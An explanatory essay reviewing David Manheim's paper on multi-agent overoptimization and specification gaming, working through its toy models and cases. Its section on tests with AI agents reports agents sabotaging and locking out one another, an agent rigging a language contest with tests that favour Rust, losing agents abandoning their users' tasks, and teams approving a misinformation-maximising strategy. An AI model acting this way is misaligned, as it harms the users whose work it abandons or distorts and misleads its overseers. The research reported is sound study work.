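# David Manheim's "Overoptimization Failures and Specification Gaming in Multi-agent Systems"

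## The paper, its versions and its starting point

*Overoptimization Failures and Specification Gaming in Multi-agent Systems* (2018) is a short theoretical paper by David Manheim about what can go wrong when several AI systems, each pursuing a measurable target, act in the same environment. Manheim is a policy researcher who listed the University of Haifa School of Public Health as an affiliation on *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2018), a related paper about how measurement distorts the systems it is supposed to improve. His central claim about AI is that even if every agent in a group is well aligned, meaning that it pursues what its designer wants, the group may still produce an outcome that none of the designers wanted. Manheim sorts such failures into five kinds. Two of them, accidental steering and coordination failure, can happen without ill will. In the other three, an opponent exploits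 a victim's metric, corrupts its data or alters its goal.

The paper consists of definitions, examples and, from its second version on, small sets of equations. It contains no simulations, experiments or data, and supports its claims with argument and illustrations from elsewhere.

### Goals, metrics and four ways to fail alone

A *goal*, in the paper's vocabulary, is what an agent or its designer wants. A *metric* is the measurable proxy that the agent optimizes, usually because nobody can observe the goal directly. The forum LessWrong, where much of this vocabulary took shape, has a reference page called *Goodhart's Law* that retells an old Soviet story about a factory that officials graded on the number of shoes it made. The goal was footwear that people could use, and the metric was the count. The count was a fair measure of the factory's productivity for a while, but then the factory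 raised it by making large numbers of tiny shoes that nobody could use.

The tiny shoes are a case of *specification gaming*, which means satisfying the stated objective while missing what the designer intended. They also illustrate *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about British monetary policy. In its popular form, the law is that a measure tends to stop working once someone makes it a target. Manheim's umbrella term is *overoptimization failure*, which occurs when pushing the metric beyond the range in which it tracks the goal harms the goal.

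Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separated the mechanisms behind the law, building on a list that Scott Garrabrant had posted in December 2017. Four of them can strike an agent that has the world to itself:

- Regressional failure: the metric equals the goal plus random noise, so choosing the highest score also chooses lucky noise. Height helps in basketball, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player.
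- Extremal failure from model insufficiency: somebody has learned a simplified relationship that holds well enough in the observed range. A straight line fitted to a gentle curve works until optimization moves the system to where the curve bends.
- Extremal failure from regime change: the learned relationship is correct where the data came from, and a different one applies elsewhere. Wind speed varies with height in one way below the top of the atmospheric boundary layer and in another way above it.
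- Causal failure: the intervention itself breaks the link between metric and goal. A planner who puts many windmills where the wind readings are best may change the wind enough to make the readings useless.

Causal failure differs from the other types because, as Manheim and Garrabrant point out, optimizing is enough to produce it, even without uncertainty or mistaken beliefs.

### From forum draft to journal article

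Manheim and Garrabrant also described cases with a second actor, but this was the least settled part of their scheme. Manheim put off the adversarial case in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, a forum post of 27 March 2018. He returned to it in a draft, "(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions", dated 22 September 2018 on LessWrong. The draft already had the five failures, mostly illustrated with examples involving people. Manheim intended the list to be exhaustive and free of overlaps but said he was unsure it was either, and he asked for help turning it into formal models. The text then went through four versions on arXiv.

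| Date | Text | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2018 | LessWrong draft | Five failures, mostly with human examples |
| 16 October 2018 | Version 1 | Definitions and verbal examples |
| 31 October 2018 | Version 2 | Toy models (deliberately simplified equations) |
| 28 February 2019 | Version 3 | New title and a formal definition of multi-agent failure |
| 5 April 2019 | Journal article | Publication after peer review |
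| 14 April 2019 | Version 4 | Revisions that followed peer review |

*Overoptimization Failures and Specification Gaming in Multi-agent Systems* appeared in the journal *Big Data and Cognitive Computing* in 2019 under the title *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*.

Version 3 formally defines a *multi-agent optimization failure* as one in which an agent damages its own outcome because of what other agents do. A shop fails in this sense if its pricing program keeps undercutting a rival's until both shops lose money, but not if a burglar takes its stock, because the shop didn't cause that loss itself. The mechanism inside the failing agent is still one of the single-agent failures, and the other agents trigger it. Manheim has since described every multi-agent failure as a single-agent failure that misaligned goals or poor coordination brings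 about.

In the journal text, Manheim calls the list of five "conceptually complete", though he leaves a good deal outside it. The examples mostly involve either one attacker and one victim or several individually harmless agents, so schemes that work through third parties get little attention. He also sets aside cases in which a system's output contaminates the data that people use to check it. This can happen when more police are sent to a district because of a crime prediction and then find more crime there. The list also excludes bias that a system absorbs from its training data.

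Manheim changed his claim about whether the failures were already happening between versions 1 and 3. In version 1 he treated them as a future problem. He wrote in the abstract that they were poorly understood partly because they were "not yet observed in practice", and he held in the text that they could not occur until developers had deployed several learning agents. By version 3 he described them in the abstract as "already occurring, largely unnoticed". The change is smaller than these quotations suggest, because he had already granted in an early discussion section that such failures were common in finance, among trading programs of limited complexity. In the later text he also cites a pair of Amazon pricing programs that followed fixed formulas and did not learn. If programs like those count, the failures were under way well before 2018. The newer claim is therefore more defensible,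 but it rests on a handful of examples, and nobody had counted how often the failures happen.

### Why Manheim calls the failures unavoidable

Manheim argues that these failures are "in some senses unavoidable", starting with the case of a single agent. Any model is simpler than the thing it represents. Even Go has more possible games than the universe has atoms, so a learning system must rely on an approximation built from the states it has seen. The approximation is more likely to be wrong far from those states. Optimization makes this worse because the harder an agent optimizes, the more it changes the system.

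When other agents are present, an agent needs an *opponent model* to predict how they will react. This model may be explicit or implicit, and it is often very crude. For example, a system may treat everyone else as random noise or assume that nobody is hostile. Refining the model leads to a regress, because agent A's best move depends on how B will respond, B's response depends on B's model of A, and that model includes B's guess about A's model of B. No finite agent can represent the whole series, so every agent stops at some level.

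Manheim relies on a theorem from Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's 1970 paper "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system" to connect incomplete models to failures of control. From this he concludes that a controller whose model is simpler than the system it controls can never control that system perfectly.

In *Multi-agent overoptimization and embedded agent world models*, posted on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI safety research), Manheim argues that game theory has not already solved these problems. Game theorists get clean solutions, he writes, by assuming that players are ideally rational and know one another's objectives, but real agents meet neither condition. Letting the players be uncertain about one another's objectives does not remove the difficulty, because the true objective may lie outside the possibilities they consider. A reader replied that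 the simplifying assumptions are harmless in some cases, since fishers would overfish even if they all knew exactly what would follow. That seems right, and it counts against part of Manheim's diagnosis. He attributes all five kinds of failure to models that leave out other agents' behaviour, but overfishing can happen even when everyone's model is perfect, so better modelling would not prevent it.

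Manheim's use of Conant and Ashby is also looser than it looks. Their proof shows that the simplest of the best possible regulators responds to the system's state according to a fixed rule, and such a rule can treat many different states alike. A thermostat distinguishes only "too cold" from "warm enough", yet it controls the temperature well. A model can be much simpler than its system and still be adequate, provided that the differences it ignores do not matter for the task. Manheim needs the further premise that they do matter. That is plausible when the model leaves out other agents who respond to the controller's own moves, but it has to be argued case by case.

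Even where control is imperfect, it need not be harmful. In the regressional case, Manheim and Garrabrant note that selecting for a high metric still raises the expected goal. Suppose the goal and the noise are independent, and both follow a bell curve centred on zero with the same spread. An option that scores 4 on the metric then has an expected goal value of 2, which is half its score but still well above the average of zero. Their formula for regime change also allows the goal to recover. The goal equals the metric plus a constant *x* up to a threshold *a*, and the metric plus a different constant *y* beyond it. If *y* is smaller than *x*, the goal drops by the difference at the threshold and then climbs again, exceeding its previous peak once the metric passes *a* + *x* − *y*. Lasting harm requires a relationship between metric and goal that turns downward and stays there, which Manheim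 assumes outright in one of his toy models.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, made this dependence precise. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimizing the metric is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it does damage. They prove that which law holds depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between metric and goal, that is, on how often very large errors occur. Long tails favour the strong law. So if every model is incomplete, some error is guaranteed, but whether it does damage depends on how the errors are distributed.

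Interactions among multiple agents make harm more likely but not inevitable. An opponent who knows the victim's metric can look for the states in which it is most wrong, so an error that would rarely occur by chance can occur every time. Several well-meaning agents can together push a system further than any of them would alone. Manheim's more careful sentences are consistent with this reading. He writes that the *prerequisites* for the failures are necessarily present wherever uncoordinated agents interact in a complex enough system, but that the failures themselves are "mitigable or avoidable if anticipated". His argument does not establish how large the harm would be. *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*, a later forum post, includes the complaint that there has been "little compelling explanation" of why interactions among many aligned AIs might be catastrophic, and the unavoidability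 argument does not provide one.

### The poker example

Manheim's illustration of how quickly other agents complicate a problem is Texas Hold'em, the form of poker in which each player holds two hidden cards and all players share five open ones. Leave out the betting, and the number of distinct deals for *P* players is

52! / ((47 − 2*P*)! × 5! × 2^*P*).

For two players this gives about 2.8 × 10^12 deals. For three, Manheim reports 3.3 × 10^15, but the correct count is about 2.5 × 10^15. The paper's formula divides by 2*P* when it should divide by 2^*P*, because the order of each player's two cards is irrelevant. Both expressions equal 4 for two players, but for three they equal 6 and 8. The error doesn't affect the argument, because a third player still multiplies the number of deals by about 900, and a table of six has roughly 10^24.

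Betting adds far more complexity. Manheim cites an estimate by the poker researcher Darse Billings and colleagues of the size of a two-player game with at most three rounds of betting per stage. It is about equal to the number of deals in a four-player game without betting, around 2 × 10^18.

Manheim thinks poker is hard mainly because players must interpret each other's bets, more than because of the game's size. Each bet carries information about hidden cards, so players have to revise the odds after every one. They also have to allow for the bettor's strategy, because a player can bluff with a weak hand or "slow play" a strong one by betting low to draw others in. Since the others are interpreting the player's own bets in the same way, a good player chooses bets partly for what they will lead the others to believe. When Manheim wrote, programs had essentially solved one restricted two-player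 form of Hold'em and reached superhuman play in the two-player game without betting limits, but not yet in games with more players.

On 11 July 2019, three months after Manheim's journal article, *Science* published a paper online about Pluribus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook that beat professionals at six-player no-limit Hold'em. According to Science News' *Artificial intelligence has now pretty much conquered poker*, Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five opponents at a time, drawn from a pool of 13 professionals who had each won more than $1 million at the game. It won about $480 per hundred hands.

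Pluribus bears directly on Manheim's argument because it modelled its opponents very little. Brown and Sandholm write in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that the program learned by playing against five copies of itself, then played a fixed strategy that "does not adapt to the observed tendencies of the opponents". During a hand it searched a limited distance ahead. At the edge of that search it considered only five of the many ways each player might continue, according to Technology Networks' *"Superhuman" AI Plays Five Pros Off the Poker Table*. In Facebook AI's *Pluribus first AI to beat pros in 6-player poker*, the developers write that they aimed to beat people in practice, and that with more than two players their algorithms are not guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone).

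Manheim was right that nobody would represent the whole game and that any workable opponent model would be a drastic simplification. His inference that imperfect opponent models "will be vulnerable" has less support. Noam Brown, one of the two developers of Pluribus, told Discover for *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold'em* that it wins even when professionals have time to study its strategy and adapt. Manheim also warned that training by self-play can entrench a system's mistaken assumptions, but here self-play produced a strategy that worked against opponents Pluribus had not trained with. Not adapting to its opponents may even have protected Pluribus, since, as Brown and Sandholm note, a player who departs from balanced play to exploit somebody else becomes exploitable.

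Poker is an easy test, though, because chips are both what the program maximizes and what its designers want it to win, which leaves no gap between metric and goal to exploit. The rules also prevent players from tampering with the deck or the scoring, and no amount of greedy play can ruin the game for everyone at once. Pluribus is good evidence that an agent can do well with a crude model of its opponents when its metric is exactly right, but most of the failures Manheim lists begin with a metric that is only approximately right.

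## Failures without an opponent: accidental steering and coordination failure

Manheim defines accidental steering as what happens when several agents change a system in ways that at least one of them did not anticipate, and the change triggers one of the single-agent failures. Coordination failure happens when agents clash even though their goals are potentially compatible. Manheim gives two toy models of each, none of which includes numbers.

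### Model 1.1: a limit that only a group can reach

In Model 1.1, "group overoptimization", several agents push on related parts of one system. Agent *i* can raise the metric by at most α_i, and beyond a point *a* the metric stops tracking the goal. No agent can reach that point alone, but together they can pass it:

each α_i < *a*, but α_1 + α_2 + … > *a*.

Up to *a*, the metric equals the goal. Past it the relationship reverses, so every further gain on the metric harms the goal.

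Suppose *a* is 10 and each of three agents can add 4 to the metric. One agent brings the metric to 4 and two bring it to 8, and the goal rises with it. The third brings it to 12, which exceeds *a*, and the metric and goal no longer agree. An engineer who had tested any one of these agents alone, however thoroughly, would have found that the metric and goal agreed in every state the agent could produce.

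How much damage the third agent does is hard to say, because the printed equation is loose. Manheim changed it between versions 2 and 4, and under the paper's later title it reads:

M_i = G_i where M_i ≤ *a*

M_i = M_i(*a*) − G_i where M_i > *a*

The second line uses M_i as both a number and a function. If M_i(*a*) means the metric's value at the limit, which is 10 here, the goal drops from 10 to zero as soon as the metric passes the limit, and a metric of 12 gives a goal of −2. The accompanying prose describes only a change of direction, which suggests that the goal rises to 10 and then declines gradually, reaching 8 when the metric is 12. The model's point holds on either reading, but it is unclear whether the goal should drop suddenly or gradually past the limit.

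Manheim also suggests that agents might drift into this position because, without coordination, each will probably find it easier and more rewarding to push on a factor that no other agent is pushing on yet. The agents then spread out across different factors, and none of them encounters the crowding that might have alerted it to the others.

### Model 1.2: the catastrophic threshold

Model 1.2 has a cliff by design. Each agent controls one variable, *x*_i, and its metric is simply that variable. The goal is the same for everyone and depends on the sum *S* of all the variables:

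M_i = *x*_i

G_i = *a* + *S* where *S* ≤ *T*

G_i = *a* − *S* where *S* > *T*

Here *a* is just a constant, and *T* is the threshold. The agents are collaborating, but none of them can see the others' variables.

Suppose that *a* = 0, *T* = 10 and there are four agents. If each sets *x* to 2.5, the sum is 10 and the shared goal is +10. If each then raises *x* to 3, the sum is 12 and the goal drops to −12, even though every agent's own metric rises by a fifth. If only one agent raises *x* to 3, the sum is 10.5 and the goal still drops to −10.5.

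The number of agents matters as much as how hard each one pushes. Ten agents at *x* = 1 are exactly at the threshold, and the goal's value is +10. Adding an eleventh identical agent changes it to −11. A developer could therefore cause the failure by deploying one more copy of a system that had worked well until then.

Manheim overstates the difficulty when he writes that, because the agents cannot see one another's variables, there is "no obvious way" to keep their combined impact below *T*. If they knew *T* and how many of them there were, each could stop at its equal share, 2.5 in the four-agent case, without seeing the others' variables. The harder problem is finding the threshold, and Manheim notes that people often don't identify such limits until something breaks.

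### Models 2.1 and 2.2: bidding against an ally

In Model 2.1 the agents divide a fixed resource. Each has limited funds, spends part of them (*c*_i) on bidding for the resource, and spends some or all of the rest (*s*_i) on using what it gets. Its share is its bid divided by the sum of all bids. In slightly simplified notation:

R_i = *c*_i / (*c*_1 + *c*_2 + …)

G_i = U_1(*s*_1, R_1) + U_2(*s*_2, R_2) + …

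The goal is to maximize the total that all agents produce. Bidding for a resource is zero-sum, because a larger share for one agent means a smaller share for another, but using the resource can benefit everyone. If an agent spends money to outbid an ally, neither of them can use that money.

The paper leaves the utility function U unspecified, so the size of the loss is anyone's guess. For an illustration, take two agents with funds of 10 each, and let each agent's utility be the square root of its spending times its resource share. An agent that treats the other as a rival, and bids *c* against the rival's bid *d*, maximizes

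√((10 − *c*) × *c* / (*c* + *d*)).

When both do this, they settle at bids of 3.33. Each gets half the resource and has 6.67 left to use it with, so their total output is 3.65. If both had made token bids, each would still have got half, and total output would have been 4.47. Competing therefore reduces output by 18% without changing how the resource is divided. With ten such agents the loss is 27%, and it approaches 29% as the number grows. The loss is bounded under this utility function, whereas crossing the threshold in Model 1.2 makes the whole result negative.

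Model 2.2 gives all the agents an identical reward function. The goal printed for Model 2.1 is also the same for every agent, because it is a sum over all of them. The models differ in that Manheim's remarks on Model 2.1 allow agents to vary in what they prefer and how well they use the resource, so a weak agent may capture a share that a stronger one would have used better.

If the two agents in the illustration both wanted the highest total, and knew that they shared this goal, each would bid next to nothing. The failure occurs only if they don't know each other's goals, or if each agent's metric counts only its own output. Manheim's own example is research funding. Even if every project benefits everyone, scientists with different preferences compete for the same pool of money, and the effort they put into winning grants is lost to research. He thinks this sometimes causes a net loss,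 but gives no figures.

### The book, the cod and the laboratories

The best-known of the paper's real cases comes from April 2011. In the post *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen described how a member of his laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Amazon listed used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from about $1.7 million. Once a day the seller "profnath" set its price at 0.9983 times that of another seller, "bordeebook", and some hours later bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Together, these changes raised both prices by roughly 27% a day, doubling them about every three days. At that rate, a book priced at about $100 would take about seven weeks to reach the peak in the post's title. The day after the peak, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed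 to $134.97.

Each rule makes sense if the other seller's price stays fixed. Profnath apparently wanted to be slightly cheaper than everyone else. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't own a copy and had to charge enough to buy one elsewhere if an order came in. Neither seller anticipated the other's rule, so the case meets the definition of accidental steering, but it doesn't fit the equations. Manheim cites it alongside Model 1.2 as proof that runaway dynamics can arise in the simplest systems. But the Amazon prices rose because each seller's price depended on the other's, and in Model 1.2 no agent's variable depends on another's. As Eisen points out, any two multipliers whose product exceeds 1 will make the prices run away. The programs also weren't optimizing anything, and the harm was slight.

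Overfishing is a closer match. In Manheim's version, each group catches the local fish it can see, until the total catch across regions passes a threshold and the population collapses. (He calls this a "coordination failure" but lists it under accidental steering, so the line between his two categories is not sharp.) The cod fishery of eastern Canada collapsed in much this way in the early 1990s. Carson, Shackell and Mills Flemming (2017) recount in *Local overfishing may be avoided by examining parameters of a spatio-temporal model* that catches stayed high until the seemingly sudden end, as did the catch per unit of effort, the industry's standard measure. Cod prefer certain grounds, and when boats thinned them out there, fish from poorer grounds moved in, so crews kept making profitable trawls in an ever smaller part of the ocean.

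This is worse than Model 1.2, where anyone who could add up the agents' variables would see the threshold coming, or at least see the total rise. Adding up the cod catches would have reassured people, because the size of the catch was a poor guide to how many fish were left. The late discovery also qualifies the objection that fishers would overfish even with perfect knowledge. Perhaps they would have, but here the people assessing the stock seem to have missed the danger too.

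Sguotti, Otto and colleagues (2019) provide some evidence for the threshold itself in *Catastrophic dynamics limit Atlantic cod recovery*. Of the 19 collapsed cod stocks they examined, two had fully recovered, six were recovering and 11 were still depleted. They fitted a statistical model in which sea temperature determines whether a stock responds to fishing smoothly or in jumps. The model passed their validity checks for 16 stocks and generally fitted better than models without tipping points. Unlike in Model 1.2, the threshold shifts as the water warms, and reducing fishing does not undo the damage. In Manheim's equation, agents who cut *x* from 3 back to 2.5 regain their +10 at once, whereas North Sea cod stayed scarce even after fishing had fallen sharply. Manheim mentions slow recovery in his text. He also concedes that fishing groups are usually selfish, so the shared goal in his equations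 doesn't describe them.

His third case is academic research. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, argue that rewarding scientists for the number of papers they publish spreads poor methods. They collected 44 reviews of statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect. For the small effects typical of social science, power averaged 0.24 and showed no sign of improvement over six decades of complaints. They then simulated 100 laboratories that never cheat. In the simulation, careful work takes longer, positive results are easier to publish, and new laboratories are more likely to copy the methods of those that publish more. When effort could vary, laboratories put in less of it over the generations and false findings multiplied. Replication slowed the decline in effort but did not stop it.

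Their formulas show how much a laboratory can gain by cutting effort. Suppose it tests only new hypotheses, of which one in ten is true, and cuts its effort from the simulation's starting level to the minimum. It then produces almost nine times as many publishable results, but the share that are false rises from 36% to 88%. It also reports more true effects, about 0.08 per time step instead of 0.05, but readers have to find them among far more false ones.

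Manheim says this work shows his failure mode "specifically occurring", but it fits only partially. The metric rises while a shared goal suffers, as in Model 1.2, but the decline is gradual and has no threshold. He also describes academics finding "novel ways" to degrade rigour, while Smaldino and McElreath stress that selection among laboratories is enough to degrade it without anyone looking for such ways. Manheim's formal definition also requires that a laboratory damage its own outcome. A laboratory that thrives on weak methods has done so only if it wanted true findings rather than a secure future.

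### Tests with AI agents

None of these cases involves learning agents of the kind the paper is about. Researchers have since created such situations on purpose. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which agents based on Claude models shared an environment. In one, agents had to get jobs through a system of limited capacity and had no other means of coordinating. They were soon sending 30 requests a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000.

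This is resource contention much as in Model 2.1, with requests in place of bids, and it was far more wasteful than the two-agent calculation suggests. Anthropic attributes this partly to the fact that copies of one model tend to make the same choice at the same moment, which the toy models leave out. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of a shared codebase the same name. If all the agents make the same mistake, they will overload a system that a more varied group might not have overloaded. The queue figures come from a single run, though, so they don't show how often this happens.

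Goals were more clearly compatible in a 12-hour project in which groups of up to 80 agents built a computer game together. Agents based on two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, proposed hundreds of often conflicting changes to the shared code and then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts mostly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents actually shared code and completed a high proportion of their changes.

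Anthropic also set up an outright conflict by telling three copies of a model to each convert the same software to a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model. Agents based on every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage the others' work and protect their own. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, but most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended by force, with one agent shutting the others out, or never settled.

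This counts as a coordination failure only if each instruction is treated as a metric for what the users presumably wanted, which was working software. Taken literally, the instructions were incompatible, because the software could not end up in three languages. The agents that reached a truce seem to have looked past the literal instructions. They recognized that the others were following conflicting orders, cleaned up the damage and in many cases asked a human to decide. Anthropic suspects that the difference lies partly in whether a model considers what the others are thinking and how they will react. That supports Manheim's emphasis on opponent models, and the harmful error here was mistaking the other agents for enemies.

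Despite their general ability, the Mythos models often locked the other agents out before making peace. The truces also did not serve every user. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which programming language performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the losing agents abandoned the tasks their users had set.

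The closest test of Manheim's central claim, that well-aligned agents can produce a badly aligned group, is *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly at Anthropic. The researchers gave 12 tasks to single models and to teams built from the same model. In ten, a consultancy had to write a business proposal in a scenario based on real enforcement actions by US regulators. The other two were software tasks: recommending news articles from a collection that included misinformation, and deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget. The researchers ran each consultancy task 15 times and each software task 50 times.

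With Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics, which for the consultancy tasks meant following principles adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher for ethics on a scale from 1 to 7. Part of that gap arose because single agents refused the job more often, and refusals received a perfect ethics score, but 2.27 points remained after Shen and colleagues removed the refusals. Because another AI model did the scoring, the researchers also had people rate 74 of the proposals without knowing whether a team or a single agent had written each one. The teams averaged 0.38 and the single agents 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1.

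The transcripts suggest how this happened. A manager agent split the task, and constraints it left out of the subtasks tended to be lost. Agents with a broad role raised ethical concerns, while those assigned to financial projections or web searches did their part without considering ethics. Other agents ignored emails from the agents that objected, and then stopped writing to those agents. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a strategy that maximized misinformation and asked a second agent for approval. The second agent approved it without comment, even though it had written a more balanced algorithm itself.

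Dividing the work left each agent with a local measure of success and nobody with the whole goal. This is the structure of Model 1.2 without the threshold. But Manheim's agents fail because they act without explicit coordination, whereas these teams had managers, email and peer review. Letting agents talk is evidently not enough if nobody acts on what they say. Shen and colleagues also sampled 90 consultancy structures and found that the gap did not depend strongly on any of their features.

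The gap depended on the model. With the newer Opus 4.5, it almost vanished in the consultancy and sepsis tasks but stayed the same in the news task, where single agents and teams improved equally.

| Task | Ethics gap, Opus 4.1 (0–1 scale) | Ethics gap, Opus 4.5 (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

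Two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in teams, and GPT-5-mini had trouble following the instructions for working in a team. Shen and colleagues chose tasks that bring business goals and ethics into conflict, and they claim only that realistic scenarios exist in which good behaviour by one agent does not carry over to a group. This shows that the failure Manheim describes can happen, but it probably isn't a fixed property of groups, since switching to Opus 4.5 removed most of the gap in two of the three settings.

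## Failures caused by an opponent: exploited metrics, false data and altered goals

Manheim's first example of a hostile agent is Enron, the Houston energy company whose traders profited from California's electricity shortages of 2000 and 2001. Manheim points out that many electricity grids rely on systems that optimize by known criteria. A company that owns a power plant and knows the criteria can schedule maintenance for times when taking the plant offline will raise prices. He adds that Enron did this legally.

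That is too generous to Enron. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tapes Reveal Enron's Power Plant Rigging*, a trader telephoned a Las Vegas power plant on 16 January 2001 and asked an employee to "come up with a reason to go down". The working plant shut down for several hours the next day, when blackouts hit about half a million Californian homes and businesses. In March 2003, ten months after the newspaper article that Manheim cites, staff at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission concluded in *Price Manipulation in Western Markets* that many of the strategies of Enron and other companies had broken rules against gaming the market. The commission revoked Enron's licence to trade wholesale electricity that June. Three senior Enron traders pleaded guilty to fraud charges.

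The regulator's staff do support Manheim on the underlying weakness, since they concluded that manipulation would have failed if the market had worked properly. In *Enron and the California Energy Crisis*, Nix, Decker and Wolf (2021) recount how Enron's traders exploited flaws in the market's computerized scheduling system. For instance, the traders deliberately overloaded parts of the grid and then collected payments for relieving the congestion. This resembles what Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to claim it.

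The traders also filed false information about supply and demand, and one of them admitted in a plea agreement that false schedules had increased the congestion payments. The scheme therefore combined an exploited rule with false data, two kinds of failure that Manheim classifies separately. Nix and colleagues add that Enron could not have manipulated the market without the active help of partner firms. Manheim's list largely leaves out such alliances.

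### Model 3.1: poor options with noisy scores

In Model 3.1 the victim V picks whichever option has the highest score, and the opponent O influences which options are available:

G_V = *x*

M_V = *X*, where *X* ~ normal(*x*, σ²(*y*))

G_O = −*x*

M_O = (*X*, *y*)

An option's true value to the victim is *x*, and the score the victim sees is *X*. The score is right on average but contains random noise, and the amount of noise depends on another property of the option, *y*. The opponent wants the victim to end up with a low *x*. Manheim writes that the opponent selects cases where *y* is large and *X* is small. He presumably means a small *x*, because a victim looking for high scores would pass over a low-scoring option.

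Suppose one option is certain to be worth 5 and scores exactly 5. The opponent adds 20 worthless options whose scores have noise with a standard deviation of 5. Each has only a 16% chance of scoring above 5, but the best of the 20 scores averages about 9.3, and at least one beats the sure option about 97% of the time. The victim would have gotten 5 without the opponent but now usually gets nothing. Even with only four worthless options, at least one would outscore the sure option about half the time.

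When a single agent selects on a noisy metric, a high score still tends to mean a better result, but if an opponent makes only the bad options noisy, a high score almost always means a worse one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang link the harm from over-optimization to how often very large errors occur. An opponent that chooses which options the errors affect can do harm even with normally distributed noise, where very large errors are rare.

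A more careful victim would discount noisy scores. If it knows how noisy each option is, and expects the true values of unfamiliar options to follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 5, it should halve the noisy scores. An option then has to score above 10 to beat the sure 5, and there is still a 37% chance that at least one of the 20 will. To avoid the trap altogether, the victim has to consider who supplied the options. If it knew that a hostile agent had, it would expect them to be worthless whatever they scored. This supports Manheim's view that the victim's real weakness is an incomplete model of its opponent.

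Manheim's examples fit the equations only loosely. A chess program may learn which openings a particular opponent plays worst. An attacker may reconstruct a machine-learning model from its answers to queries and use the copy to find inputs that the original gets wrong. In both cases, the attacker adds no noise but looks for situations that the victim handles badly.

### Model 3.2: using the victim's own selection

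Manheim adapted Model 3.2 from his paper with Garrabrant, where it illustrates Campbell's law. This is the social scientist Donald Campbell's observation that the more people base decisions on an indicator, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it. The model has two equations:

M_V = G_V + *X*

M_O = G_O × *X*

The victim uses a metric that mixes its goal with something irrelevant, *X*. The opponent sees this metric and then chooses its own metric, which is the opponent's goal multiplied by *X*. The opponent selects states that score well on its own metric, and the victim chooses from the remaining states.

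Suppose that *X* and G_O are each +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and ignore G_V for the moment. There are four equally likely states:

| *X* | G_O | G_O × *X* | Does the opponent keep it? | Does the victim pick it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | Yes | Yes |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | No | Not available |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | No | Not available |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | Yes | No |

G_O still averages zero in the two states that the opponent keeps, and it would also average zero if the victim chose from all four states and picked *X* = +1. When the opponent selects first and the victim second, G_O is always +1, because the opponent has chosen the states so that the victim produces the outcome the opponent wants when it raises its own metric.

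Whether this harms the victim depends on how the two goals are related, which the equations don't specify. If the goals are unrelated, the victim can still find states with a high G_V and loses nothing. Suppose instead that they are directly opposed, so that G_O = −G_V, and that G_V is also +1 or −1. Without an opponent, the victim would pick the state in which its metric is 2 and its goal is +1. The opponent keeps only states in which *X* and G_V have opposite signs, so the metric is zero in all of them and the victim can only guess. If *X* is +2 or −2 instead, the metric is highest exactly where G_V is −1, so the victim reliably picks the worst outcome for itself.

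Manheim also claims that if *X* follows a bell curve with mean μ, G_O and M_O are uncorrelated before any selection and become positively correlated only among the states the victim picks. This claim, which also appears in his earlier paper with Garrabrant, holds only if μ is zero. When *X* is independent of G_O, the covariance of G_O and M_O equals μ times the variance of G_O, so if μ is positive, the opponent's metric is positively correlated with its goal before any selection. The opponent can still exploit the victim in that case, but its metric is not "purely parasitic", Manheim's term for a metric that is useless without the victim's actions.

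### Models 4.1 to 4.3: false and hidden evidence

In Model 4.1 the victim learns from public data about the world and uses what it learns to choose actions. The opponent creates false events for it to learn from. In Model 4.2 the opponent hides true events instead. In Model 4.3 the victim chooses which data to collect, so the opponent can plant sources that look especially informative. For these models, Manheim defines symbols for the data and the rewards but derives nothing from them.

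Manheim uses customer reviews as an example. Suppose a product has ten five-star reviews and ten one-star reviews, for an average of 3. If the seller posts ten fake five-star reviews, the average rises to 3.67. The average also rises to 3.67 if the seller instead talks five of the ten dissatisfied customers out of posting. A shopping program that looked for the most informative reviewers might be vulnerable to the attack in Model 4.3, since the seller could create accounts that seemed unusually well informed.

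Another example is market spoofing, an illegal practice in which a trader posts orders and cancels them before anyone can fill them. Other traders see what looks like strong demand and buy, and the spoofer can profit from the price change. Traders can also hide true evidence by trading privately or in dark pools, which are venues that do not display orders publicly.

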